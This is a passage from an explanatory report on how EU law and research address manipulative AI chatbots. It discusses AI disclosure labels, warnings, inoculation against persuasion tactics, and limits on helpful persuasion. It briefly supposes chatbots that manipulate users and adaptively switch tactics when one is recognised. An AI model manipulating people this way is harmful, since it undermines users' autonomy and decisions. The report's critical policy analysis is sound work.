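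Simulated users avoid some of these privacy problems and let auditors give every chatbot the same test. But a simulator accurate enough to detect manipulation could also help someone train a manipulator. That risk is probably acceptable for short-term effects, because a large company can already study those effects in its own users, while outside auditors usually can't. Simulators are much less useful for long-term effects such as dependence, which researchers still have to measure in real people.

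### Labels, warnings and inoculation

The AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless it is obvious, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms that the 2026 amendments didn't delay this duty. But the label may not make people harder to persuade. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.7 points on average. Most people believed the labels, yet messages labelled as AI were not significantly less persuasive than the rest.

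Warnings about the technique have mixed results. Fabio Carrella and colleagues found in 2025 that political adverts matched to people's personalities remained more persuasive than mismatched ones even when people had been warned about the targeting. A more active exercise was better at helping people notice targeting. In two experiments with 828 people, published in 2021, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that filling in a short questionnaire about their own personality improved participants' ability to spot adverts aimed at them by up to 26 percentage points. The experiments measured only recognition, not whether people who recognised a targeted advert were less likely to buy the product.

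Training against phishing has been disappointing. In a 2025 study, Grant Ho and colleagues ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months on about 19,500 employees at a US healthcare organisation. Trained employees fell for the simulated attacks only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. An organisation gets more protection from passkeys, which don't work on a fake website even if the employee is fooled.

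Inoculation shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works, so that they recognise it later. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices. The videos clearly improved recognition in controlled experiments with 6,464 people. When the researchers ran them as YouTube adverts in a field study of about 22,600 people, recognition improved by about five percentage points, measured by a single question usually asked within a day.

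These benefits fade unless people get reminders. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025, from five experiments with 11,759 people, that the effects of inoculating texts and videos can last a month, while those of games seem to fade faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory helped. A more serious problem is that some inoculation games made people more suspicious of true and false news alike, without improving their ability to tell them apart, according to Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham's reanalysis of earlier trials.

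Most of these trials used fixed messages. A chatbot that adapts to the individual can drop a tactic the person recognises and try another, so the results may overestimate how well people would be protected against it. Delay may help more because it doesn't depend on recognising the tactic. For example, EU law gives people 14 days to cancel most online purchases, so they can reconsider away from the chatbot.

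### Could strict rules block helpful messages?

Health services and teachers also try to change what people do, and testing helps them do it better. In 2013 the British government tried eight versions of a web page inviting people to join the organ donor register on more than a million visitors. According to Deceptive Design, 2.3% joined after seeing the basic page. Adding a question about whether they would accept a transplant raised this to 3.2%. Personal conversations with AI can help too. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

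Article 5 wouldn't ban the question on the donor page, which was honest and in plain sight, or the conspiracy chatbot, which relied mainly on evidence. The Commission says transparent persuasion with accurate information is legal, and the significant-harm condition protects most health messages anyway. The Commission also allows subliminal techniques in medical treatment if the patient gives explicit consent and the treatment meets legal and medical standards.

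The Commission may even be too permissive here. It says a therapeutic chatbot can legally use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. It also says the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits, but subliminal influence is hidden by definition, and the example doesn't mention whether users agreed to it. A health service could easily ask for consent first.

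The objection is stronger for organisations that can't afford legal advice. Many of the bans' terms depend on the facts of each case, so a small charity with a mental-health chatbot might drop a useful feature because it can't tell whether a regulator would object. More worked examples from the Commission would help the charity more than a weaker ban, which would also protect companies that test their appeals on lonely people.
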